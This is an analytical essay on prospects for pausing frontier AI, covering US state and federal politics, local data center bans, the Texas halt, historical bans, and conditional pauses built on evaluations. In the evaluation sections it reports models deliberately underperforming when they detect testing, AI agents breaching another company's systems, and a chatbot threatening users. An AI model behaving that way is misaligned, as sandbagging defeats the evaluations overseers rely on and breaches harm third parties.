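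Governors can still weaken or stop a bill, as Newsom and Hochul showed, and so can the White House. Utah's HB 286, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters still backed Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5 in a June primary.

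The federal government has also put heavier pressure on states. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But only Congress can settle the matter by statute, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

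The speed of state lawmaking helps evaluation rules much more than it helps pauses. A state can require a safety plan or an audit from any large developer that does business there, wherever the developer trains its models. If the state banned training within its borders, a developer could move the work to another state, and the state would lose the jobs and taxes without slowing AI much.

### Can the two flanks pass a pause?

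Supporters of a pause have hoped to get the missing votes by uniting the populist left and right. In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers, and Hawley soon expressed sympathy with their concerns. Leicht argues that such a coalition cannot pass a pause, and that any pause it did pass would be bad. He is addressing people who already fear a catastrophe, so his argument does not depend on thinking that the risks are small.

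Leicht's first reason for doubting the coalition's chances is that a law would need 60 votes in the Senate. Sanders and Hawley have agreed before, for example on capping credit card interest, without getting a law. Leicht argues that moderates distrust ideas backed by both ends of the political spectrum, because supporting them can get moderates called radical. Moderates can even gain by attacking a pause, since it is an easy way to show donors and voters that their own AI bills are not hostile to growth.

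The reaction to the data center bill supports this part of his case. He reports that within hours, Democratic moderates such as Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill's premise, using phrases like "idiocy" and "China First". Six months later, Warner asked the Senate to pass a testing bill.

Leicht expects a successful coalition to produce a bad law because its members want different things. It would include people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and nearly all of those causes have more supporters than catastrophic risk does. In a compromise, the provisions that matter most to safety advocates would be the easiest to trade away. The law might halt construction but drop the export controls, or slow product releases without restricting companies' internal development. An approaching presidential primary would add to the pressure to pass the domestic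 part before any treaty.

The same groups cooperated successfully against preemption. Leicht thinks that was easier because they only had to block a proposal. People who disagree about what an AI law should contain can all vote against a freeze on state laws, but they would have to agree on the text of a pause to pass one.

Later events fit his contrast between the flanks and the center less well. He sees moderate bipartisanship as the usual route to successful policy, but the FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party, has not passed either. The polls also suggest that support for a pause reaches well beyond the flanks, since slightly more of Trump's voters chose a pause than chose to continue. Because neither kind of bill has passed, it is not yet possible to tell how much of the difficulty in passing a pause comes from its sponsors and how much from Congress.

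### How supporters of a pause reply

Supporters of a pause reply that a bill can be useful without passing. A demand for a pause may widen the range of policies that politicians consider respectable (the Overton window), making an audit or a licence look moderate by comparison. Supporters add that if safety advocates ask only for basic reporting, nobody in the debate will propose anything stronger. The 2023 open letter asked for both a pause and milder rules.

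Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, and Leicht thinks it needs a moderate wing that shares the radicals' goal but prefers softer means. He found no such wing in spring 2026. Moderates were condemning the data center bill, and a recent AI proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin seemed to him to address a different problem. He also feared that moderates would take up popular worries about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

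By December the moderate wing was more visible. Senator Schiff's licensing bill and the SAFE AI draft, from two Democrats and a Republican, both stopped short of a general pause. According to Transformer, Anthropic had said in June that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The order of events fits the supporters' claim, but Mythos and the Hugging Face breach came in the same months and could have led to the same proposals without the campaigners.

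Asking for a pause also creates a political problem, especially for supporters of milder rules. Opponents can quote an advocate's support for a pause to discredit a reporting bill by the same person, and can say the bill is only a first step toward a pause.

The other reply is that advocates may not expect a pause to pass now, but want a proposal ready to adopt after a serious accident. Barnett and "Compute Pause Button" make the same argument for building verification tools early.

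Congress tends to act after shocks. Solender points out that after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, it passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with votes from both parties. The first two laws spent money and benefited many districts. The gun law is a closer parallel to a law slowing AI, because it restricted something that a well-organised group wanted to protect.

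The summer of 2026 tested the crisis theory on a small scale. AI agents broke into another company's systems, employees of the leading developers warned of extinction, and large majorities wanted AI to slow down. Congress responded with letters, caucuses and new bills, while the president, who had called the fears a hoax, endorsed voluntary audits. Nobody had died, so a worse accident might still have a different effect. But it would also leave legislators very little time to write a law, and Leicht's worry about a hasty domestic pause would be most serious then. Supporters of a pause can answer that the best protection against a hasty one is a text drafted in advance that already includes the export controls and inspections.

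## Where have pauses and bans been adopted, and what was different?

Governments have stopped technologies before, and some have recently stopped parts of the AI industry's growth. Most of these bans cost the most influential companies little, as we would expect if a pause on frontier AI fails because it is expensive, hard to verify and easy to escape. However, several bans passed even though they were easy to escape.

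### Local limits on data centers

By the end of September 2026, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned new data centers, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*. On 3 November, voters in ten states considered dozens more restrictions.

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to a later, complete count in The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many reports said that 33 of 45 measures restricted data centers and passed, a figure from a tracking website's count early the morning after the vote. Only one of the other 12 had lost at that point, while six restrictions were ahead and five places had posted no results, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

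Other totals differ partly because they cover different periods or count different things. Ballotpedia counted all of 2026 and found that 46 of 47 decided measures favored limits (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*). In Ohio, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counted 18 communities, while FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 21 restrictions. Wilmington alone voted on four zoning changes, which would account for the difference. The industry's one clear win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

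Few of these measures were outright bans. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the result, since the article itself reports that at least six localities banned construction. Other places capped a site's power demand (often at 25 megawatts), paused approvals for as little as 180 days, or gave residents a vote on large projects. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

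Local bans on data centers mainly cost developers and landowners money, though a town that refuses a data center also gives up jobs and tax revenue. Local governments already controlled zoning, and anyone could see whether a developer was building. If the developer moves to another town, the ban has still worked for residents who objected to the noise and water use next door, but it would not help a town that feared a dangerous AI model, because the model could be trained elsewhere.

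The votes are weak evidence of support for a pause on AI development. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) points out that voters were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strained infrastructure, not AI research. The votes are better evidence that industry money does not always prevent a ban. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in making that ratio look high, but the result would be striking even if the ratio were much lower.

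### How much the local limits stopped

Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis compared more than 300 local pauses with records of planned projects. The firm found that these pauses and New York's statewide pause had probably delayed three data center projects with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 11 percent of the planned capacity in the affected areas and equals 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to open nationwide in 2027. The estimate leaves out a Texas freeze on environmental permits.

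Most local data center pauses only stop officials from accepting new applications, so they do not affect projects that already have permits. A short pause may also expire before a developer needs approval. Michigan had 45 local pauses but almost no planned projects for them to delay. TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026) reported that Guilford County, North Carolina, was considering a pause although it had no applications pending.

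This fits the cost explanation, because a pause is easier to adopt where there is nothing to stop. Officials sometimes rescinded or vetoed pauses when more was at stake. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year pause in May and rescinded it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NY state pauses new large data center projects in US first* (2026).

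In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more while state officials wrote environmental standards. Digital Realty, a data center operator, told Reuters that investment would probably go elsewhere (*New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium*, 2026). That would hurt New York but still relieve its power grid. Hochul had weakened the RAISE Act seven months earlier, but she was evidently willing to order a pause, at least on construction her state could do without.

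Congress moved more slowly than the states, and even a mild bill on data centers' power costs fell short in the Senate, 57 to 43, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026).

### The Texas halt

Texas is harder to reconcile with the view that governments do not stop an industry they want to grow. Its data center market was the fastest-growing in the country, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, praised the investment. On 3 August 2026, he ordered regulators to audit data centers waiting to join the state's main power grid and to connect none until the audit was complete. "Any project that fails to comply" would be refused a connection, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

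The audit covered each project's owners, finances, tax breaks, power, water and effects on neighbours. Large users had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The state therefore had a practical reason to find out which projects were serious.

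The Texas order combined a halt with an audit. Unlike an AI developer under the Illinois audit law, a data center had to wait for the result, so the delay lasted longer if officials were slow. But the extra delay may have been modest. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, had already planned most of the checks and moved them to the start of its review.

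The August order also might not have covered projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory, or sites that generated all their own power, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On 21 September, Abbott closed part of this gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects. The law firm Bracewell, cited by Tom's Hardware, thought the permit halt applied whether or not a project was waiting for a grid connection.

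On 3 November, Abbott lost re-election to Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits later that month, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Campaigners objected that the public had not seen the results.

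ERCOT was due to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later. By 3 December, developers had answered for 95 percent of the projects, but they were willing to have individual answers published for only six of more than 400 projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa could extend the halt when she takes office.

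The Texas halt weakens the claim that a government committed to growth will not impose a pause. Abbott acted during an election campaign, on an issue that voters in both parties cared about, and he needed no new law. He could also use grid connections as a point of control, because large data centers usually need them. But the halt delayed the construction of data centers without restricting AI research, so a developer could go on training models in the data centers it already had, in Texas or anywhere else.

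### Bans on particular uses of AI

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Its original list of eight prohibited practices, in force since February 2025, includes scoring people on their social behaviour, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures, and using AI to infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than double the maximum for breaking the duties on frontier models.

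The EU's bans on certain AI uses mostly affect companies that sell surveillance tools and the employers and agencies that would use them. A frontier developer can comply without changing how it trains a model. National governments were more willing to ban tools they did not need themselves. The European Parliament wanted to forbid police from using live facial recognition in public places, but the governments won exceptions for searches such as those for missing people and suspects in serious crimes.

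Some of these practices are easier to observe than others. Staff may know that their employer is using cameras to judge their moods, but a person manipulated by an AI system may never notice. A company can't avoid the law by moving abroad, because the law also covers foreign providers when people use their systems' output in the EU. The harmful use may continue outside Europe, but Europeans are still better protected.

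The United States has banned publishing intimate pictures of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May. Publishing such a fake of an adult is punishable by up to two years in prison. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove the pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

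The law's lead sponsors in the Senate were Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their talks on a frontier safety bill stalled in September 2026, and that same month single senators blocked two other AI safety bills by refusing unanimous consent. Both senators were involved in both years, under the same Senate rules, so veto points alone cannot explain the different results. The conduct the law banned had identifiable victims, many of them teenage girls, and hardly anyone wanted to defend it.

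Civil liberties groups objected that the removal rule could lead platforms to take down lawful material. Large technology companies supported the act. It left them free to develop image models, so a legislator could vote for the ban without slowing AI development. Victims can usually see and report a published picture, although a site abroad may ignore the report.

### Four cases from outside AI

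#### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer genes, though nobody had been hurt. The scientists could not enforce their request, but there is no well-established case of anyone ignoring it.

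About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to its risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. It later relaxed them as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared.

The pause delayed the work of a fairly small group of researchers by several months, at a time when the technique had almost no commercial value. Outsiders could not easily see what happened in a laboratory, but a scientist who broke the pause would have gained little without publishing the result, and publishing would have revealed the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from an advance it keeps secret.

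#### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research can involve altering a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked scientists with existing or private funding to pause voluntarily.

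Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, and began reviewing each risky proposal before funding it. President Trump ordered a new suspension of federally funded work of this kind in May 2025.

The government could act without Congress because it was funding the research, and officials could learn from grant applications what the scientists planned to do. Laboratories abroad or with private funding could continue the research. The White House accepted this limitation, perhaps because it could at least stop funding dangerous work. Private investors fund most frontier AI development, so withholding grants would do little to slow it.

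#### The partial nuclear test ban, 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout had given the public a visible reason to object. An American test in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Negotiators then struggled to agree on a ban that included underground tests, because the Americans wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than the Soviets would accept. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests and banned the others, most of which each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

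The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty strongly supports the view that verification matters. It also shows how governments can make a ban acceptable by leaving themselves a substitute, in this case underground testing. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground, and kept improving their weapons. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

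#### Ozone, 1985–87

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but countries could not agree on international limits. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, they agreed only to cooperate on research and monitoring and to share information.

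Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production and consumption of the main CFCs in half by 1998. They tightened the limits several times, and developed countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

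DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted regulation, but in 1986 it accepted the need for international limits. CFCs brought in a small share of its income, and it had a good chance of selling the replacements. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, gave developing countries more time and, from 1990, included a fund to help them switch. These terms gave countries less reason to stay out and host CFC factories displaced from member countries.

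Monitoring also helped catch later cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Training a banned AI model would leave no comparable trace in the air.

### The cases side by side

The last row adds a general pause on frontier AI for comparison.

| Case | Who bore the cost | Who had authority | Easy to observe? | Could it move? | Visible harm | Substitutes |
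|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data center limits | Developers, landowners | Local officials and voters | Yes | Yes | Noise, water use, power bills | Other sites |
| Texas halt | Data center developers | Governor and state regulators | Yes | Yes, to other states | Strain on power and water, partly feared | Other sites |
| EU prohibited practices | Sellers and users of the tools | EU lawmakers | Some practices | Not while serving the EU | Some | Often, including human judgment |
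| US ban on intimate fakes | Publishers, platforms | Congress and president | Yes, once published | Partly, to foreign sites | Identifiable victims | Lawful images |
| Recombinant DNA | Some biologists | Scientists, by persuasion | Mostly through publication | Yes, but scientists abroad also paused | None | Other experiments |
| Gain-of-function funding | 21 projects | White House, as funder | Yes, in grant applications | Yes | Laboratory accidents | Safer studies |
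| Partial test ban | Weapons programmes | Nuclear powers | Yes, mostly | Yes, underground | Fallout | Underground tests |
| Ozone limits | CFC makers and users | Governments, by treaty | Largely | Yes, but trade rules discouraged it | Ozone loss | In development |
| Frontier AI pause | Developers, investors, customers | National governments, jointly if worldwide | Sites yes, training less so | Yes | Security breaches; catastrophe still hypothetical | Existing models only |

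The explanation that best fits these cases is that the bans required relatively little sacrifice. None made a leading company give up its main source of growth, though Texas came closest by delaying data centers that AI companies wanted. Most of the bans also left a substitute, such as another site, another chemical or an underground test. A pause would leave a frontier AI developer without a close substitute, because it is trying to make a more capable model.

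The cases give less support to the idea that nobody will act first if the activity can move elsewhere. Towns, New York and Texas all acted alone, because much of the harm they feared came from having the data centers nearby. Relocation mattered more for ozone because a factory anywhere could damage the same atmosphere, so governments wrote trade rules to discourage factories from moving. The dangers that supporters of an AI pause fear most would also cross borders.

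Visible harm helped to pass most of these measures, but the DNA pause shows that it isn't essential. A small group of experts took a hypothetical danger seriously when there was little to lose by waiting. Many AI researchers have also signed calls for a pause, but they don't control AI companies' budgets.

These cases give mixed support to the least-coercion hypothesis. On ozone, governments moved from less to more coercive measures, starting with research and later imposing limits. With recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, the pause came before the detailed safety rules. The recombinant DNA pause was also voluntary, so it severely restricted the work without coercing anyone. A single scale of strictness therefore can't show both how much a measure restricts research and how coercive it is.

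Executives ordered the pauses in New York, in Texas and on gain-of-function funding under existing powers, and said what would end each one: new standards, a finished audit or a new policy. That approach would be easy to copy, but a president using it to pause AI training would need a legal power over private companies as direct as a governor's control of permits, and courts might not accept a broad reading of older laws.

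### Bans that failed

This section covers cases where a pause or ban passed, so they cannot show how often such proposals fail. If eight of ten successful bans addressed a visible harm, but so did 80 of 100 failed ones, visible harm would have made no difference to whether a ban passed. The failures above, in Maine, Hill County and the nuclear testing pause of 1958–61, are too few to show whether visible harm helps.

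The ballot measures give a fairer count, because trackers recorded defeats as well as victories. But even 40 out of 41 is weak evidence of how a typical proposal would do. More than half of the measures began with citizens, according to Mother Jones, and campaigners are most likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. A statewide proposal in Ohio did not qualify for the 2026 ballot, so it is not counted as a defeat.

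## Do evaluation rules lead towards a pause or take its place?

Governments first agreed to monitor ozone depletion and only later agreed to limit the chemicals that cause it. Some supporters of AI evaluation rules expect the same order, with tests revealing a danger and giving governments the evidence to stop it. Critics expect governments to treat testing as enough and developers to cite their test results as a reason to continue. The events of 2026 partly support both views. OpenAI and Anthropic halted work several times, more often after accidents than after tests. But as far as the public record shows, no Western government has stopped a frontier model because it failed a capability evaluation.

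### The case for testing first

A government that wants to stop a profitable industry has to justify this to voters and judges. They can dismiss a forecast of catastrophe more easily than a test result, which describes something a particular model did. Officials who run tests also learn which systems a pause would need to cover. Lawmakers can require a halt if a model produces a certain test result, which is the idea behind a conditional pause.

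Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must put specified safeguards in place and delay the model's development or release until then. People who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment. Those who think the danger is close expect it to require safeguards soon, while those who think the danger may never arrive expect it to require little more than some tests.

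Companies were the first to take up the idea of a conditional pause, in a form described in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted each developer to state which capabilities it could handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would have to stop until those safeguards improved. METR did not expect voluntary policies to be enough. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and people then argued over whether these policies were a better form of pause.

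Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that such policies are a way to pause. He reasoned that anyone who wants a temporary pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. He thought both would give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already had. He also expected voluntary policies to make regulation easier, because governments know what to do when 80 percent of an industry follows a standard and the rest ignore it.

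In Hubinger's plan, companies promise to stop at certain capability levels and governments turn the promises into law. The plan depends on the difference between capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something harmful if it tried, and safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. Hubinger believed that careful researchers could already do capability evaluations reliably, but that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations. Researchers would have to understand models' inner workings well enough to rule out hidden aims before models became able to take control from people. Otherwise, the law would block more powerful models, and companies would have to move money from building models to understanding them.

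In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky backed conditional pauses more reluctantly. He would have preferred an immediate global pause in work on more capable AI and on more of the chips used to train it, but he supported conditional pauses because far more people could agree to them. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

Karnofsky also feared a badly designed pause. A law that stopped large training runs but not chip production or better training methods could lead to a sudden jump in capability once the pause ended. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training above a computing threshold, even with weak enforcement at first, but not an executive order that the next president was likely to cancel. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argues that a company's policy makes a pause more likely if the company can't build safeguards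 quickly enough, but does not replace regulation.

Some supporters of evaluation do not want it to lead to a pause. Leicht, who opposes a pause, proposes transparency rules first, then a closely supervised market for outside assessors, and finally narrow measures against whatever problems the assessors find.

### From a test result to a halt

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model might cross the "tripwire" if it gave this person a better than 10 percent chance of success. Nobody can test this directly without risking a real weapon. A company could instead give volunteers a similar but harmless laboratory task and compare those who use the model with a control group.

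Suppose 40 volunteers use the model, and the company will act if at least five of them succeed, which is more than 10 percent. If the true success rate is just above 10 percent, the company will miss the danger about 63 percent of the time because fewer than five volunteers will succeed. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the company acts when a model seems close to the tripwire. If the company acts at three successes instead, it will miss the danger only about 22 percent of the time, but it will also stop a model with a true success rate of 4 percent about 21 percent of the time.

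Now suppose the company uses this buffer, and five volunteers succeed with the model while one of 40 succeeds without it.

| Step | In the example | Where discretion enters |
|---|---|---|
| Set the tripwire | A 10 percent chance of success, with a buffer that starts at three successes in 40 | The company decides how much risk to accept and which weapons count |
| Run the test | Five of 40 succeed with the model, one of 40 without it | Testers decide how hard to push the model and whether the harmless task is a fair stand-in |
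| Read the result | The model counts as close to the tripwire | Managers can accept the result or order another trial |
| Check the safeguards | Hired attackers still get weapons advice out of the model | Someone must decide how rare such failures have to be |
| Halt | No release and no further training | The company can invoke an escape clause or rewrite its policy |
| Resume | The attackers fail, and thieves are very unlikely to get the model's files | The company chooses who confirms this |

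If the model made no difference, at least five of the six successes would still fall in its group about one time in ten. Scientists usually want that chance to be one in twenty or lower before claiming an effect, so a manager could honestly call the result inconclusive. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but could take months, and the company would have to decide whether to keep training in the meantime. If a law required the halt, as the FRONTIER Act would in some cases, officials would face the same question.

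The escape clause exists because of competition. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary policies let a company stop complying if a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model. *Coordinated Pausing* explores another option, in which developers would all pause when one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. Companies that agreed to this without government backing could face the antitrust problems that already discourage them from slowing down together.

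If a test result can force a company to pause, the company also has a reason to avoid finding that result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic made this argument when, in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Companies may therefore test their models more honestly when the results have no consequences, but then nobody has to act on those results.

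Karnofsky, who had worked on the new policy, later defended the change. According to a comment under *RSPs are pauses done right*, he said in an interview that a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did "was never the intent". The commenter replied that Anthropic's first policy had said other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Karnofsky's 2024 paper also described Anthropic as committed to pausing when necessary, but recommended escape clauses. Readers in 2023 could reasonably have understood the first policy as a firmer promise than it turned out to be.

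*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes weakening this incentive with an approach borrowed from bank regulation. Controls on a model would tighten gradually as several measures of its risk worsened, though a particularly alarming test result could tighten them at once. A company would then lose less by reporting a slightly worse result than if one extra point on a test stopped all its work.

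### The case that testing takes the place of stopping

Campos (2023) objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that scaling policies reverse the burden of proof. In other dangerous industries, a company must show that its risk is below a stated level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to have an estimated rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years. A developer that cannot estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe would fail such a standard, however well its model did on tests. Under a scaling policy, the same developer can continue because no test has shown a danger.

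Campos wanted companies to call their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state in each one that governments should not adopt it as public policy, whereas Hubinger's plan was for governments to adopt nearly the same policies.

Critics who replied to Hubinger worried about how politicians would understand the policies. One feared that governments would find the policies convincing even though they were inadequate, and thought this would be worse than having obviously inadequate ones. Hubinger said he shared this worry and saw it as a reason to campaign for better policies. Another critic feared that the policies would make it respectable to assume that the next model was safe. This critic calculated that even a 1 percent risk of extinction from each tenfold increase in computing power amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

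Karnofsky had also admitted that governments might write companies' policies into law and go no further. He thought the risk was worth taking because politicians would treat those policies as a minimum if the public demanded strict rules. Even without that demand, he thought, getting conditional pauses into industry standards would be progress.

Later events partly confirm the critics' fear. California and New York passed laws requiring developers to publish safety plans, but dropped the clauses in earlier bills that could have blocked a finished model's release. In early 2025 a reader revisited Hubinger's post and judged that his plan looked worse than before. About a year and a half after publishing its policy, even Anthropic had not specified the safeguards that its next level of dangerous models would need, and durable regulation seemed unlikely to arrive in time.

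But legislators went beyond published plans. Illinois later required audits, and by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed licensing and a power to block releases. If evaluation rules relieve the pressure to act, they had not relieved it enough to prevent those bills. That summer's breaches also added pressure, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without them.

### Waiting for proof

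A government that decides to test first also has to decide how much evidence would justify stopping. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding strong evidence can become a way to avoid acting. They compare recent arguments about AI with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research while delaying regulation. One of their examples is Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he said California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

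The available evidence is also one-sided, because companies decide much of what gets disclosed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, but the company never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if employees write down a product's dangers, an opponent could use the document in court. A good record can also mislead people. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

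Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process rules, such as a duty to print nutrition facts. They argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one, but that it is a reason to pass process rules at once. They list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. A supporter of a pause might instead take limited understanding as an argument for stopping now.

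A pause is a substantive rule, so a government could pursue all 15 of these goals and still postpone a pause until stronger evidence arrived. Casper and colleagues also answer companies that fear process rules will lead to heavier regulation. They say this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded policymakers to go further. This is the most modest form of the stepping-stone argument, because they expect process rules to produce better evidence but don't predict what governments will do with it.

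Barnett doubts that the evidence would arrive in time. Testing usually requires a trained model, and once that model exists, it may be too late to prove that every copy is gone. A model that couldn't cause a catastrophe itself could still be too dangerous to create if it could speed up AI research enough to produce a successor that would. Barnett adds that standard tests often miss important abilities, and that researchers struggle to translate a score into a level of risk.

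Yet Barnett's early measures include compulsory reporting, and could also include outside audits and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Without the information these provide, a government might not know when to restrain development. Barnett and Casper's team therefore agree on much of what a government should do first, but disagree about whether it can safely wait for the results.

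Even a well-run test can miss a capability. Karnofsky notes that a model may show it only after someone words the request differently, trains the model further or gives it more tools. A model can also look more capable than it is if its training data included questions similar to those in the test. Mehta cites experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed. An evaluator who sees a reassuring score must therefore consider whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

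Testers with more access have a better chance of finding out. Mehta suggests weighting each hour that experts spend attacking a model by how much of the model they can examine. The illustrative weights run from 1 for full access to the model's internals to 0.2 for access only through its ordinary interface, so 1,000 hours of fully independent testing through that interface would count as 200.

Finally, people may raise the threshold for a pause when a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI system showing what looks like deceptive behaviour. Models have since met those conditions, or nearly met them, and companies have continued development. This is some evidence that thresholds move, but nobody committed to those conditions in 2020, and it is easy in hindsight to pick conditions that models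 have already met.

### What stopped work in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work. The companies made every decision in the table themselves, and no law is reported to have required any of the halts. Several of the halts involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

| What stopped | What caused it | How long | Since then |
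|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls (August) | A capability assessment | Until the work met the controls | Release began on 3 September |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Breaches during its own tests | Several weeks | Anthropic released new models in September |
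| OpenAI's training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (September) | Incidents involving its agents | No end date | End unconfirmed |
| Public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests | No new date | Release unconfirmed |

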